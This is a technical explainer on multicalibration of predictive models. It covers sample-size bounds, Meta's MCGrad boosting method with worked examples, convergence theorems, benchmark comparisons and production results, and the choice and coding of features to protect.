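A team with less data could accept a weaker guarantee called calibrated multiaccuracy. It requires calibration over the whole population, but in each group only the average score has to be right. The term 1/ε³ then becomes 1/ε^2.5, which at ε = 0.01 is 100,000 instead of a million. Lu and colleagues prove that random scores can achieve this rate, but that fixed scores need more data unless the number of groups is extremely large. A model could meet this guarantee even if, for women, its high scores were too high and its low scores too low, as long as the two errors cancelled out.

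### Classes too large to list

The formula for long lists assumes that the method can go through every group, which it can't do for a class such as all small decision trees. In October 2026, Okoroafor analyzed the case where the method can reach the class only through a routine that takes weighted examples and returns the rule that fits them best. Counting the rules is no longer useful in this case, so Okoroafor measured the class by its VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of people that the rules can divide into members and non-members in every possible way.

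Okoroafor's algorithm needs about d/ε³ people, while a method that can list the groups needs about 1/ε³ + d/ε². With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, that is a billion people against 11 million, again ignoring constants. The best earlier algorithms of this kind needed at least 1/ε⁷ people. When d is at least about 1/ε, no method that uses the routine a reasonable number of times can do much better in the worst case. But the proof relies on classes built to be difficult, and decision trees may be easier. Ordinary tree-building software looks for a good tree, not the best one, so it doesn't automatically come with this guarantee.

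Checking someone else's model can be harder than training a calibrated one. Okoroafor proves that, for some classes of groups, even approximating the multicalibration error of a given model is NP-hard, so a fast method is unlikely to exist. The problem is hard because a group's scores can be too high at some values and too low at others. A model with 100 different scores has 2^100 possible patterns of such errors, and the auditor has to find the worst combination of pattern and group. A faster test exists, but with 100 scores it can underestimate the error by a factor of ten. If a regulator used it and found an error of 0.01, the actual error could be 0.1, even with unlimited data.

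## How does a method protect features instead of groups?

Ordinary tree-building software is fast and can search through combinations of columns too numerous to list, though it isn't guaranteed to find the worst miscalibrated group. Two recent methods use this software to correct a model's scores. One still needs a yes-or-no column for every group, while the other takes features such as age and country.

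### Trees that still need a list

In *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*, Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025) correct a base model's scores with boosted trees of depth two. Each tree has one test on the base score, such as whether it is at least 0.15, and one on group membership, such as whether the person is an adult in the US. The two tests give four leaves, each with its own number. For each person, the method adds the number from the matching leaf of every tree to the base score. It chooses the trees to minimise the mean squared error.

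"Discretization" means sorting scores into fixed ranges, as the 2018 algorithm does. Choosing their width is awkward because wide ranges lose precision and narrow ones contain too few people. The trees don't need a preset width because their cut-off points come from the data.

The paper's guarantee depends on a link between calibration and squared error. As in the 2026 papers on sample size, the multicalibration error is the largest total gap for any group, weighted by the share of the population it affects. If this error is above α, some further set of trees would lower the mean squared error by more than α². So if a second run of the method could lower the squared error by at most ε, a condition Jin and colleagues call loss saturation, the multicalibration error is at most √ε, apart from allowances for rounding and a limited sample.

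They checked this by running the method twice on six prediction tasks. The largest improvement from the second run was 0.0001, on a task about whether people earn more than $50,000, and the second run slightly increased the test error on two tasks. This is weaker support than it seems, because the multicalibration error can be as large as the square root of the improvement. An improvement of 0.0001 therefore still allows an error of 0.01, which for a group with 10% of the population could mean scores that are wrong by 10 percentage points. The check also measures only the improvement the software achieved, and the best possible trees might have achieved a larger one.

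On five of the six tasks in the experiments, the method left its worst-calibrated group with a smaller error than either of the two older multicalibration methods did. But someone had to define the groups, and for the tasks based on US census data, Jin and colleagues made about 50 from race, gender, age, education and occupation. They divided age into five bands, shortened the occupation codes to two digits, and kept a category only if it held more than 1% of the data. None of these groups combined two attributes, so there was no group for women over 60, for example.

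### Replacing the groups with features

MCGrad, a method Tax and colleagues developed at Meta, doesn't need those columns. A user supplies a table with the base model's scores, the outcomes and the features to protect. The software's download page gives an example with two features, country and content type, and sums up the approach as "Pass features, not segments". A feature can be a number, such as age in years, or a category, such as country.

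The method gives the trees one more column, which contains the model's own score. The trees can then split on age, country and score in any order, so a branch can select people in the US who are at least 18 and have a score between 0.15 and 0.25. This takes four splits, the most a single tree can have under the default limit of five leaves. The branch combines a group with a score range, as the definition of multicalibration does. Without the score column, the trees could only correct the average score of US adults.

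Suppose a model gives 6,000 people a score of 0.20:

| | People | With the outcome | Rate | Outcomes above prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 18 or over | 2,000 | 600 | 30% | 200 |
| US, under 18 | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 0 |
| Canada, 18 or over | 2,000 | 400 | 20% | 0 |
| Canada, under 18 | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 0 |

The data contain each person's age and country, but no column that marks adults. LightGBM, the tree-building software that both methods use, compares possible splits by how much each would reduce the loss. It approximates this with a value for each set of people:

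(outcomes above prediction)² / (sum of f(1 − f))

Here f is a person's current score. The sum in the denominator, called the Hessian, measures how sharply the loss curves. Each person with a score of 0.20 adds 0.16 to it, so the sum for all 6,000 people is 960 and their value is 200²/960, or 41.7. The gain from a split is the combined value of the two sides minus the value of the undivided set.

A split by country gives 200²/480 = 83.3 for the US and zero for Canada, a gain of 41.7. A split at age 18 gains only 20.8 because it groups Canadian adults with American ones, so the tree splits by country first. Within the US, a split at 18 gains another 41.7. If 200 of the American adults are aged 18 to 20, a split at 21 would gain only 31, because it would group those 200 with the minors. The tree ends up with a leaf for US adults because the model's error changes at 18, and the legal age of adulthood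 plays no part in the split.

### One correction by hand

MCGrad makes its corrections in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), and 1/(1 + e^−F) turns log-odds F back into a probability. For the US adults:

- The score of 0.20 has log-odds of ln(0.20/0.80) = −1.386.
- The actual rate of 0.30 has log-odds of ln(0.30/0.70) = −0.847.
- The log-odds must therefore rise by 0.539.

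The same shift of 0.539 would raise a score of 0.90 to 0.94, whereas adding 10 percentage points would raise it to 1.00, or certainty.

Each tree makes a small part of the correction. For the US adults, the first tree calculates a step of 200/320 = 0.625 and multiplies it by a learning rate of about 0.029. This raises their log-odds by 0.018 and their score from 0.200 to 0.203. Each tree removes about 3% of the error that remains, so the default 94 trees bring the score to about 0.293.

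Suppose lawmakers raise the age of adulthood from 18 to 19. A team using Jin and colleagues' method has to rewrite the column "is an adult in the US" and run the method again. MCGrad's input stays the same because it contains ages in years. If the outcomes also stay the same, the corrected scores also work for the new definition, because Americans aged 18 and those aged 19 or over both have scores close to their actual rate of 30%.

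If the new law changes people's behaviour, the team has to retrain the correction on new outcomes, but it doesn't need a new membership rule because the new boundary follows a column the team already has. A tree couldn't separate out the new Middle Eastern or North African category using a column that records those people only as "White".

### Why minimising the loss leads to multicalibration

The trees minimise the log loss, a standard measure of error for predicted probabilities. For a person with outcome Y and score f, it is

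L = −[Y ln f + (1 − Y) ln(1 − f)]

If we write the score f in terms of its log-odds F, the derivative of the loss with respect to F is f − Y.

Let f₀ be the base model's score and h(X, f₀(X)) a rule that is 1 for everyone in a particular leaf and 0 for everyone else. The rule can depend on the score as well as the features. Suppose the correction adds an amount w to the log-odds of everyone in that leaf, and call the new score f₁. The derivative of the average loss with respect to w is then

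−E[h(X, f₀(X)) · (Y − f₁(X))]

At the minimum, no small change in w can reduce the loss, so the derivative is zero:

E[h(X, f₀(X)) · (Y − f₁(X))] = 0

In the example, the condition requires the new scores of the 2,000 US adults to add up to the 600 outcomes among them, which they do if each score is 0.30. At the original score of 0.20, they add up to 400, which is 200 too few. The average is therefore 200/6,000, or +0.033, so raising w reduces the loss.

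If this holds for every leaf that the trees could form, it holds for every group and score range that they can express. Multicalibration requires almost the same equation:

E[h(X, f(X)) · (Y − f(X))] = 0

The difference is that the same score f appears in both places. In practice, boosting only approximates the minimum, as the score of 0.293 shows.

### Why one pass is not enough

The first pass calibrates the new scores within the old score ranges. But users of the corrected model act on the new scores, which sort people into different ranges.

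A simple case shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a base model gives everyone a score of 0.25, and the population consists of four equal-sized groups. To keep the arithmetic easy, suppose the trees add to the score directly and minimise squared error, and that each tree can use age or country but not both. The best they can do in one pass is the following:

| | Actual rate | Score after one pass | Error |
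|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 50% | 0.45 | 5 points too low |
| US minors | 20% | 0.25 | 5 points too high |
| Canadian adults | 20% | 0.25 | 5 points too high |
| Canadian minors | 10% | 0.05 | 5 points too low |

The average score now matches the outcome rate among adults, minors, Americans and Canadians. Since everyone started with the same score, the new scores satisfy the trees' condition for all four groups. But among adults with a new score of 0.45, 50% have the outcome.

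A second pass can correct this using the new scores alone. It adds 5 points to scores above 0.35 or below 0.15 and subtracts 5 points from those in between. All four groups then have the right score. The trees still can't combine age and country, but the score column now contains information about both.

MCGrad's trees can combine age and country, so they could solve this case in one pass. The problem returns when an error depends on more features than one tree can combine. Jin and colleagues construct such a case for their own method, with three overlapping groups and a base model that gives everyone the same score. One pass leaves an error, and a second removes it. They consider the case unrealistic because a base model usually contains some information. But the problem also occurs outside invented cases. When Tax and colleagues limited MCGrad to one round, its Multicalibration Error more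 than doubled on 6 of 11 benchmark datasets.

### The full procedure

MCGrad therefore repeats the correction, each time using the scores from the previous round:

1. Set aside some of the data for validation, convert the base scores to log-odds, and measure the log loss on the validation data.
2. Fit boosted trees to the remaining data. The columns are the protected features and the current log-odds, and the trees' output is added to the current log-odds.
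3. Multiply everyone's new log-odds by a single factor θ, chosen to minimise the loss on the training data.
4. Measure the loss on the validation data again. If it has fallen, return to step 2 with the new scores. If not, discard the latest round.
5. Start again from the base scores and fit the chosen number of rounds to all the data, including the part set aside.

If hₜ is the total output of the trees in round t, the new log-odds are

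Fₜ = θₜ · (Fₜ₋₁ + hₜ)

The rescaling in step 3 makes up for the low learning rate, which tends to leave the log-odds slightly too close to zero. Suppose two sets of people have log-odds of −2.0 and +2.0 but should have −2.1 and +2.1. Multiplying by 1.05 corrects both sets, along with everyone in between. A tree can only add a fixed amount in each leaf, so approximating a multiplication would take many trees. According to Tax and colleagues, θ is typically very close to 1.

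Step 4, called early stopping, is necessary because every round adds more trees, and enough trees can fit chance patterns in the training data. Suppose the validation loss is 0.412 for the base model and 0.405, 0.403 and 0.404 after the first three rounds. MCGrad discards the third round and refits two rounds on all the data. If the first round had failed to reduce the loss, MCGrad would have kept the base model's scores.

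Tax and colleagues present this as a guarantee that MCGrad doesn't harm the base model. It is a useful safeguard, but it concerns the average loss over the validation data, so a small group's scores could get worse while the average improved. The software also refits the model to more data after the check, so the final model differs from the one that passed. A team that wants an independent measure of the result needs a separate test set.

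Meta's *Source code for mcgrad.methods* shows how the software applies these steps. With data on fewer than about 2.5 million people, it divides the data into five parts, trains five versions that each leave out a different part, and averages their losses on the parts left out. With more data, it sets aside 40% once as a single validation set. It tries at most 100 rounds by default. Users can also base the stopping decision on the Multicalibration Error instead of the log loss, which would make the check more sensitive to the groups included in that error.

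To correct a new person's score, the software applies the saved rounds in order. In each round, it adds the output of the trees, multiplies by θ, and puts the result in the score column for the next round. It also reports how much each feature contributed to the first round's splits. A team that listed ten features could learn from this that most of the error was related to country, for example, but would have to look further to find out which countries.

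### Limiting corrections to extreme scores

Giving the trees the model's own score creates a new way to overfit. Suppose a fraud model gives some people scores near zero. A tree can put its cut-off just below the lowest-scoring person in the training data who committed fraud, so nobody below the cut-off in that data did. Pushing all their scores towards zero then lowers the training loss, even if some of these people have a real chance of committing fraud.

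A minimum number of people per leaf does little to prevent this. If a leaf contains 200 people who each have a true probability of 0.001, there is an 82% chance that none of them has the outcome. The leaf is larger than MCGrad's default minimum of 160 people, but it contains almost no information about how far below 0.001 the scores should go.

Tax and colleagues therefore set a minimum for the leaf's Hessian, the same sum of f(1 − f) that LightGBM uses to compare splits. A score near 0 or 1 adds very little to this sum, so a leaf with extreme scores needs many more people. They use a minimum of 20:

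| Score of everyone in the leaf | Amount each person adds | People needed to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 80 |
| 0.20 | 0.16 | 125 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | about 2,020 |
| 0.001 | 0.000999 | about 20,020 |

For low scores, the rule in effect requires about 20 expected outcomes in each leaf. The scores of the 200 people at 0.001 total only 0.2, so those people can't have a leaf of their own. The rule can also miss real errors. If the model gives 1,000 people a score of 0.01 and 3% of them have the outcome, their scores are too low, but they total only 10 expected outcomes, so the group can't have a leaf until its scores rise or the team collects more data.

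The paper calls 20 the default, but the default settings in Meta's code don't include it. Unless the user sets a value, LightGBM's minimum applies, which is 0.001 according to Meta's *Source code for mcgrad.tuning*.

### What is proved for the training data

Tax and colleagues prove that, with a suitable step size, the loss on the training data never rises from one round to the next. They show that the multicalibration error is small if the next round would barely change the scores and the trees come close to the best possible correction. But they don't prove that the changes eventually become small, so in principle each correction could keep creating new errors for the next one.

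Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting*, fill this gap. All five of the paper's authors also worked on MCGrad. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. If a round changes the scores by a certain amount, it lowers the training loss by at least a constant times the square of that amount.
2. The training loss can't fall below zero, so the squares of all the changes have a limited total, however many rounds there are.
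3. After T rounds, the smallest squared change is therefore at most that total divided by T, and the smallest change is at most a constant divided by √T.

Each round calibrates the new scores within the old score ranges. If the scores have hardly changed, the old and new ranges are nearly the same, so the multicalibration error on the training data must be small. The upper limit on this error therefore also shrinks as 1/√T, so running four times as many rounds halves the limit.

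The theorem applies to the best round, which may not be the last. It also assumes that the trees in each round come close to the best possible correction. If they always fall short by some amount, the error may stop shrinking at a level that depends on the shortfall. For the log loss, the scores must also stay away from 0 and 1, where the loss curve flattens. This condition can fail if the trees can perfectly separate the people with the outcome from those without it.

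Under stricter conditions, Haimovich and colleagues prove that each change is at most a fixed fraction of the one before. If the fraction is one half, ten rounds shrink the changes by a factor of about 1,000. If the limit were only 1/√T after T rounds, guaranteeing the same reduction would take about a million rounds.

This faster rate applies to squared error, with the best possible correction in each round. It also requires that a small change in the scores only slightly affects the corrections available in the next round. Ordinary decision trees don't meet this requirement, because a tiny change in score can move a person across a cut-off. They still came fairly close in the paper's experiments on five regression datasets. The changes shrank by a roughly constant factor on some datasets but levelled off on two, California Housing and Adult.

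None of these theorems covers MCGrad exactly as Meta uses it. The result for the log loss leaves out the rescaling by θ, and the results with rescaling are for squared error.

### What is proved for new data

A model can be perfectly multicalibrated on its training data because it has memorised chance errors. Haimovich and colleagues therefore also give a limit for people outside the training data. Let n be the number of people in the training data and p the number of separate rules, based on features and scores, that the correction can combine. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the multicalibration error on new people is at most about

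(p/n)^(1/6)

if the number of rounds grows as (n/p)^(1/3). Eight times as much data therefore justifies twice as many rounds, but halving the limit on the error takes 64 times as much data.

This guarantee is weak when there are many possible groups. With a million people and one rule for each of the 162,000 combinations of age range and country from the first section, (p/n)^(1/6) is about 0.74 even before the constants are included, so the formula guarantees almost nothing. Haimovich and colleagues don't claim that the exponent of 1/6 is the best possible, and the real error may be far smaller.

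The theorem also assumes that the base model was trained on other data, that each round finds the best possible correction without rescaling, and that the rules change smoothly with the score. Trees with sharp cut-offs on the score violate the last assumption. The theorem shows that this kind of method can work on new data, but a company can't use it to predict how well MCGrad will protect its users.

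More rounds are not always better, because the first part of the error shrinks with every round while the room for overfitting grows. In the experiments, the multicalibration error on test data fell at first and then rose on some datasets, including California Housing and German Credit, even though it kept falling on the training data. On the smaller datasets, the test error rose by up to about a third from its lowest point.

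Without rescaling, test error was lowest within two rounds on the three datasets with 2,000 records or fewer, and at around the sixth round on the two with more than 20,000. Five datasets are too few to confirm the formula for the number of rounds, and Haimovich and colleagues recommend choosing that number by validation, as MCGrad does.

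## How well are named groups protected when only features are given?

The theorems don't show how well MCGrad will protect a particular group, so the evidence has to come from experiments. The most informative experiments give a method only features and then test its scores on named groups.

### The benchmark

Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on 11 public datasets, most of them from the American Community Survey. The datasets have about 11,000 to 3.2 million records and 10 to 139 features each. The base model was always a logistic regression, which adds up a weighted contribution from each feature. Every correction method started from the base model's scores.

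They measured the Multicalibration Error (MCE) on two sets of groups. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) had defined the prespecified groups, fewer than 15 per dataset, for *When is multicalibration postprocessing necessary*, an earlier comparison of such methods. A program generated the many unspecified groups by combining feature values.

| Method | What it received besides the scores | Average cut in MCE, unspecified groups | Average cut in MCE, prespecified groups |
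|---|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | Features | 56.1% | 54% |
| Boosted trees of Jin and colleagues | The prespecified groups | 11.9% | 51% |
| 2018 algorithm | The prespecified groups | 1.4% | 36% |
| Isotonic regression | Nothing | 9.6% | 16% |

On the unspecified groups, MCGrad had the lowest error on 10 of the 11 datasets. It reduced the error by between about 3% on a medical spending survey, where the base model showed little sign of error, and over 90% on employment data. Each of the other three methods increased the MCE on three or four datasets.

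This test favours MCGrad, because the unspecified groups are combinations of features that it could search, while the two older multicalibration methods were given only a few columns marking group membership. It is a good test of what happens to groups left off the list, but it doesn't show which algorithm is better.

The prespecified groups are a harder test for MCGrad because the other two methods were given the exact groups used in the evaluation. MCGrad was still best on five datasets, Jin and colleagues' method on three, and the 2018 algorithm on two. The uncorrected model was best on the remaining dataset, which covers credit card defaults. The averages of 54% and 51% are close enough to call a tie.

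MCGrad protected the named groups about as well as the best method that was given a list of them, but its predictions for those groups weren't fully calibrated. Its MCE on these groups was above 3 on nine of the 11 datasets, whereas a perfectly calibrated model would average about 1.6 on a single group and somewhat more on the worst of a dozen. On the income data from all US states, the MCE was 6.3, which corresponds to an error of about 3 percentage points.

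### The same algorithm with and without a list

The benchmark's main comparison changes both the algorithm and the information it receives. The paper's appendix includes a variant of MCGrad labelled "group features", which allows a closer comparison.

The paper never defines this label. On the unspecified groups, the variant's results are almost the same as those of Jin and colleagues' method, which received only membership columns. The variant therefore probably received those columns instead of the full set of features, though it might have received just the few features that define the groups, such as age and sex. Either way, it had much less to search than ordinary MCGrad.

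The table shows the MCE on four of the datasets.

| Dataset | Groups tested | Uncorrected | Ordinary MCGrad | "Group features" variant | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | Prespecified | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| | Unspecified | 13.9 | 4.8 | 13.9 | 14.0 |
| Travel time to work | Prespecified | 18.7 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| | Unspecified | 21.6 | 6.8 | 18.7 | 18.7 |
| Public health insurance | Prespecified | 22.2 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 6.5 |
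| | Unspecified | 40.5 | 8.4 | 32.8 | 32.1 |
| Moving house | Prespecified | 9.1 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| | Unspecified | 52.4 | 5.9 | 55.2 | 54.9 |

On the named groups, the variant's MCE was 9% to 44% lower than ordinary MCGrad's in eight of the 11 datasets. On the medical spending survey, the variant made no correction, and the two versions performed almost equally. Ordinary MCGrad was slightly better on the credit card and bank marketing data.

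Averaged over all 11 datasets, the variant cut the MCE by about 58% on the named groups, compared with 54% for ordinary MCGrad, but by only about 14% on the unspecified groups, compared with 56%. Focusing on the named groups therefore helped them modestly but lost most of the protection for the unspecified groups. In the data on moving house, the unspecified groups were slightly worse off than with no correction.

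The mortgage result is weak evidence by itself. The difference between 2.8 and 3.2 is small, and the appendix gives only one figure per method and dataset, with no margin of error. The order reverses when Tax and colleagues convert the MCE to an absolute error, which is 3.7 percentage points for the variant and 3.0 for ordinary MCGrad. The income data from all states are stronger evidence for naming groups, since the absolute error there was 1.1 points for the variant and 3.2 for ordinary MCGrad.

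A list can help even when the features already determine who is in each group. One likely reason is that a tree can isolate a group with a single split on a membership column, but may need several splits on ordinary features. The tree makes each of those splits only if it reduces the loss more than the alternatives, and there are many alternatives with 139 features.

Another likely reason is early stopping. Suppose a named group contains 500 of 100,000 people, and all 500 have a score of 0.20 although 25% of them have the outcome. The error is 2.8 times what chance would produce, about as large as the MCEs that remained in the benchmark. But correcting it would lower the mean squared error over all 100,000 people by only about 0.00001. MCGrad's stopping rule depends only on the average loss, so MCGrad could easily stop before correcting this group.

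MCGrad's settings can matter more than the list. On the employment data, ordinary MCGrad had an MCE of 4.8 on the named groups when each leaf needed a total Hessian of at least 20. With LightGBM's default minimum of 0.001, MCGrad stopped after 2 rounds instead of 10, and the MCE was 14.2.

### Average and worst-case guarantees

According to Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, the guarantee that Haimovich and colleagues proved for MCGrad-style boosting holds on average over the rules that the trees can form. The average error can be small even when the error for a few rules is large, and one of those rules could describe a group that the law protects. A stronger guarantee could reassure a team that has to protect that particular group.

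Globus-Harris and Livni Navon prove a guarantee for every group in a chosen class. Their procedure resembles MCGrad, since each round receives the previous round's score as an extra feature. It needs three things:

- The learner must be able to shift the scores of a group's members within a given score range and leave everyone else's alone.
- Boosting must continue until no available correction lowers the squared error by more than a small amount.
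- Someone must round the final scores to a limited number of values.

The rounding is necessary because calibration is defined among people with the same score. If everyone has a slightly different score, each person's score is compared only with their own outcome, and even a good predictor can look badly miscalibrated.

This is closer to what a team with named groups needs, but it doesn't cover MCGrad as Meta runs it, with log loss and early stopping. It also doesn't reduce the data required. Older boosting methods need more data because they sort people into score ranges every round, while the new procedure needs it because its learner must be flexible enough to make such precise corrections.

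### Adding the groups to the features

A team can combine a list of groups with a list of features by adding each group's membership indicator as another column. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) tests this on language models that act as judges. The judge reads two answers to the same question and gives the probability that a person would prefer the first. Such judges tend to favour an answer because of its position or length, or because a model from the judge's own family wrote it.

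The paper treats each of these biases as miscalibration in groups of comparisons, such as those in which the first answer is longer. MCGrad received the judge's score and up to 32 numbers that summarise how the two texts differ, but no column for position, length or family. A second version also received columns marking membership in these groups. The table shows the largest error in any group, in percentage points, for a judge from Meta.

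| Dataset | Comparisons | Bias | Uncorrected | Features only | Features and groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU | 73,900 | Position | 12.3 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| | | Length | 22.5 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| ArenaExpl | 53,800 | Position | 16.1 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| | | Length | 16.2 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| PPE | 10,200 | Position | 15.0 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| | | Length | 16.1 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | Position | 7.4 | 6.9 | 4.7 |
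| | | Length | 13.1 | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| MTBench | 709 | Position | 15.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| | | Length | 16.2 | 13.5 | 12.3 |

On the three larger datasets, features alone removed more than half of each error in the table, and adding the groups removed more. Adding the groups also slightly reduced the bias towards the judge's own family, which was measurable on four of the datasets. Naming the groups lowered the error in all 14 combinations of dataset and bias. When the researchers repeated the test with another judge, and again with another way of summarising the texts, naming the groups still helped in most cases. The few increases in error were at most 0.7 points.

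Neither version achieved much with only 709 comparisons. A list of groups can guide a method's search, but it can't make up for missing outcomes.

In these results, how well the features revealed a group's members was a poor guide to whether the group needed naming. Decision trees could tell from the features which answer was longer about 90% of the time, yet length was the bias for which naming helped most. On the PKU data, the trees identified the position groups no better than chance, but MCGrad still cut the position error from 12.3 points to 2.8. Most of that error was probably common to both position groups, so the trees could correct it without telling the groups apart.

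*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* gives a mathematical version of this explanation. One part of the upper bound on a group's remaining error is the amount of the judge's error that the features don't capture, multiplied by the amount of group membership they don't capture. If either amount is close to zero, so is the product. Including group membership as a feature makes the second amount zero, whatever the other features contain.

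The paper also proves that this part of the error can't be removed in general without better information. Suppose half of all people belong to a group, and 75% of its members have the outcome, compared with 25% of everyone else. If everyone has the same features and a score of 0.50, the scores are right on average but 25 points too low for the group. No method can find this error from the features, but it would be obvious if the data included a membership column.

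These experiments are a useful check on Meta's benchmark because researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Trento wrote the code. The experiments may not be fully independent of Meta, because the paper specifies that its authors from these two universities wrote the code, which suggests that the paper had other authors.

### When simple recalibration is enough

In 2024, Hansen and colleagues had reached a less favourable conclusion about multicalibration. They compared methods on tabular, image and text data, using groups defined by hand. Models that were already calibrated overall tended to be fairly well calibrated within these groups too. Multicalibration methods helped models that were poorly calibrated to begin with, but ordinary recalibration, such as isotonic regression, often did about as well.

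Tax and colleagues say their results contradict this. In their benchmark, isotonic regression cut the MCE on the same kind of hand-defined groups by only 16%, compared with 54% for MCGrad. Several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement.

The choice of datasets probably matters most. Five of the 11 datasets in the MCGrad benchmark come from the 2024 study, and Tax and colleagues added the other six. The uncorrected MCE on the named groups was between 2.2 and 6.2 in the five older datasets and between 9.1 and 45.5 in the six new ones. MCGrad cut it by an average of about 28% in the older datasets, where there was less detectable error to correct, and 77% in the new ones. On two of the older datasets, about medical spending and credit card defaults, neither MCGrad nor isotonic regression improved on the base model.

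The 2024 study also predates MCGrad. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon point out that the older algorithms are sensitive to the width of their score ranges, and that a badly chosen width may do more damage with each round. In the experiments with language model judges, two other multicalibration methods often failed to beat simple recalibration on the two smallest datasets, but MCGrad beat it on all 14 combinations of dataset and bias. The 2024 conclusion may therefore still hold for the older methods on small datasets.

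Data used to correct a model in post-processing can't also be used to train it. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon read the 2024 results as a sign that training a well-calibrated model on all the data can sometimes give better multicalibration than holding some back for post-processing. Every method in the MCGrad benchmark started from the same base model, so the benchmark didn't test whether more training data would have improved that model.

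The two studies also measured errors differently. Hansen and colleagues used a smoothed estimate of the size of the calibration error in the worst group, while the MCE measures how strong the evidence of an error is. Which algorithm does better can depend on the measure. On the employment data, the 2018 algorithm had an MCE of 14.4 on the named groups, three times MCGrad's 4.8, but its worst error by the smoothed measure was 1.1 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for MCGrad. Someone who cares only about the size of the worst error would choose the older algorithm for this dataset.

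The MCGrad benchmark used only logistic regression as its base model. A logistic regression can't give older women a separate adjustment unless someone adds a column for that combination, so it leaves many errors for trees to correct. Some of MCGrad's gain therefore comes from adding a stronger model. On the mortgage data, ordinary MCGrad lowered the log loss from 0.276 to 0.254, while the "group features" variant, which had less information, lowered it only to 0.275. A team whose base model already uses boosted trees will probably see smaller gains than the benchmark suggests.

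### Speed and results at Meta

With 1,000 groups, MCGrad takes about 20 microseconds per prediction, compared with 1,292 and 5,019 for the two methods that need a list of groups. Speed matters because Meta makes over a million of these predictions per second. That would keep about 20 processors busy with MCGrad, compared with roughly 1,300 and 5,000 with the other two methods. The gap should be smaller with a dozen groups, because the 2018 algorithm's running time grows with the length of the list.

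Tax and colleagues report tests of MCGrad on 27 models on Looper, a Meta platform that tries new versions of models on real traffic and keeps those that do better. The existing models were boosted trees that engineers had already recalibrated with Platt scaling, which fits one S-shaped curve from old scores to new ones. The version with MCGrad did significantly better for 24 of the 27 models and replaced them. MCGrad can therefore improve models much stronger than a logistic regression.

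On another platform, Meta evaluated 120 models with and without MCGrad. Log loss improved for 88.7% of them, and the average calibration error over all users improved for 86%. The area under the precision-recall curve (PRAUC), which measures how well a model's scores pick out the cases with the outcome, improved for 76.7%. In a later period, log loss improved for 80.3% of 65 models.

The typical change in log loss was small, and some models got worse:

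| Change with MCGrad | First period (120 models) | Second period (65 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss, median model | −1.4% | −0.9% |
| Log loss, worst tenth of models | +0.02% or more | +1.75% or more |
| Calibration error, median model | −54% | −58% |
| Calibration error, worst tenth of models | +8% or more | +26% or more |
| PRAUC, worst tenth of models | −2.1% or lower | −4.9% or lower |

Tax and colleagues examined some of the models that got worse and mostly blamed mistakes by the engineers who set up the data. In some cases, the training and test data clearly came from different populations. In others, the engineers gave some records more weight in the training data but not in the test data.

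This explanation is plausible, but the problem remains. Early stopping checks each correction on data held out from the training set, so it can't detect that the test population is different. The same mismatch can occur without any mistake if a company's users change after it trains the correction. The paper acknowledges that MCGrad's safeguards may not be enough in that case.

None of the production figures measure how well MCGrad protected a named group. Meta judged the models by their performance and calibration over all users, and the paper doesn't report an MCE for any of the models. A model can do well over all users and still get worse for a minority. If the error in users' scores fell by 1 percentage point for 98% of users and rose by 5 points for the other 2%, the average error would still fall by about 0.9 points.

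## What must still be decided when only features are listed?

A team that uses MCGrad doesn't have to write membership rules, but its decisions still affect which groups the method can protect. It chooses the features, relies on how someone has already coded them, and keeps or changes the software's settings. It also has to decide how to check the result.

### Which features to list

MCGrad can only separate people who differ in a column it receives. If a hospital lists age and clinic but its scores are wrong for patients who live alone, MCGrad can correct that error only to the extent that age and clinic predict who lives alone.

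How much an omitted feature matters depends on the task. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, trained models on American Community Survey data with and without a column for race and ethnicity. Including the column improved predictions of who had public health insurance for nearly all racial and ethnic groups. The improvements were smaller for predictions of who earned more than $50,000. A team can run the same comparison, but only for features it has recorded.

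Listing a feature doesn't guarantee that it will help a small group. In the income task, scores for people in the "Other" racial category were miscalibrated even when the model had the race column. Fitting a separate model to each group reduced the problem, but this requires naming the groups. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the shared model may have fitted this category poorly because few people were in it. The models had no multicalibration step, so MCGrad might have done better.

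### How the features are coded

A tree can group several values in a column but can't split a single value. If a race column has five values, there are 30 ways to select some but not all of them (2⁵ − 2). None of these selections isolates a group that the column records under a broader category, as older forms record Americans of Middle Eastern origin as White. The trees can find such a group only if another column, such as birthplace, distinguishes its members.

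Age bands cause the same problem. Suppose 1,000 patients aged 18 to 29 have a score of 0.20, and 200 of them return as emergencies:

| Age | Patients | Returned | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | 300 | 102 | 34% |
| 21 to 29 | 700 | 98 | 14% |
| Whole band | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

A tree can split at 21 and correct both errors if the hospital stores ages in years. But if it stores only the age band, the scores look perfect no matter how many patients the hospital adds.

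Each feature's data type matters too. If a team enters country codes as ordinary numbers, one split can only separate the countries below some code from those above it. Isolating a country whose code is in the middle then takes two of the four splits a tree has by default.

### The smallest group that can have its own leaf

Tax and colleagues require each leaf to have at least 160 people and a total Hessian of at least 20. Since n people with the same score f have a total Hessian of n × f(1 − f), they can have their own leaf only if

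n ≥ 20 / (f(1 − f))

If the score is 2%, f(1 − f) is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, and the group needs about 20/0.0196 = 1,020 people. The minimum of 160 is large enough only when f(1 − f) is at least 20/160 = 0.125, or for scores between about 15% and 85%. Outside that range, the Hessian determines how many people the group needs.

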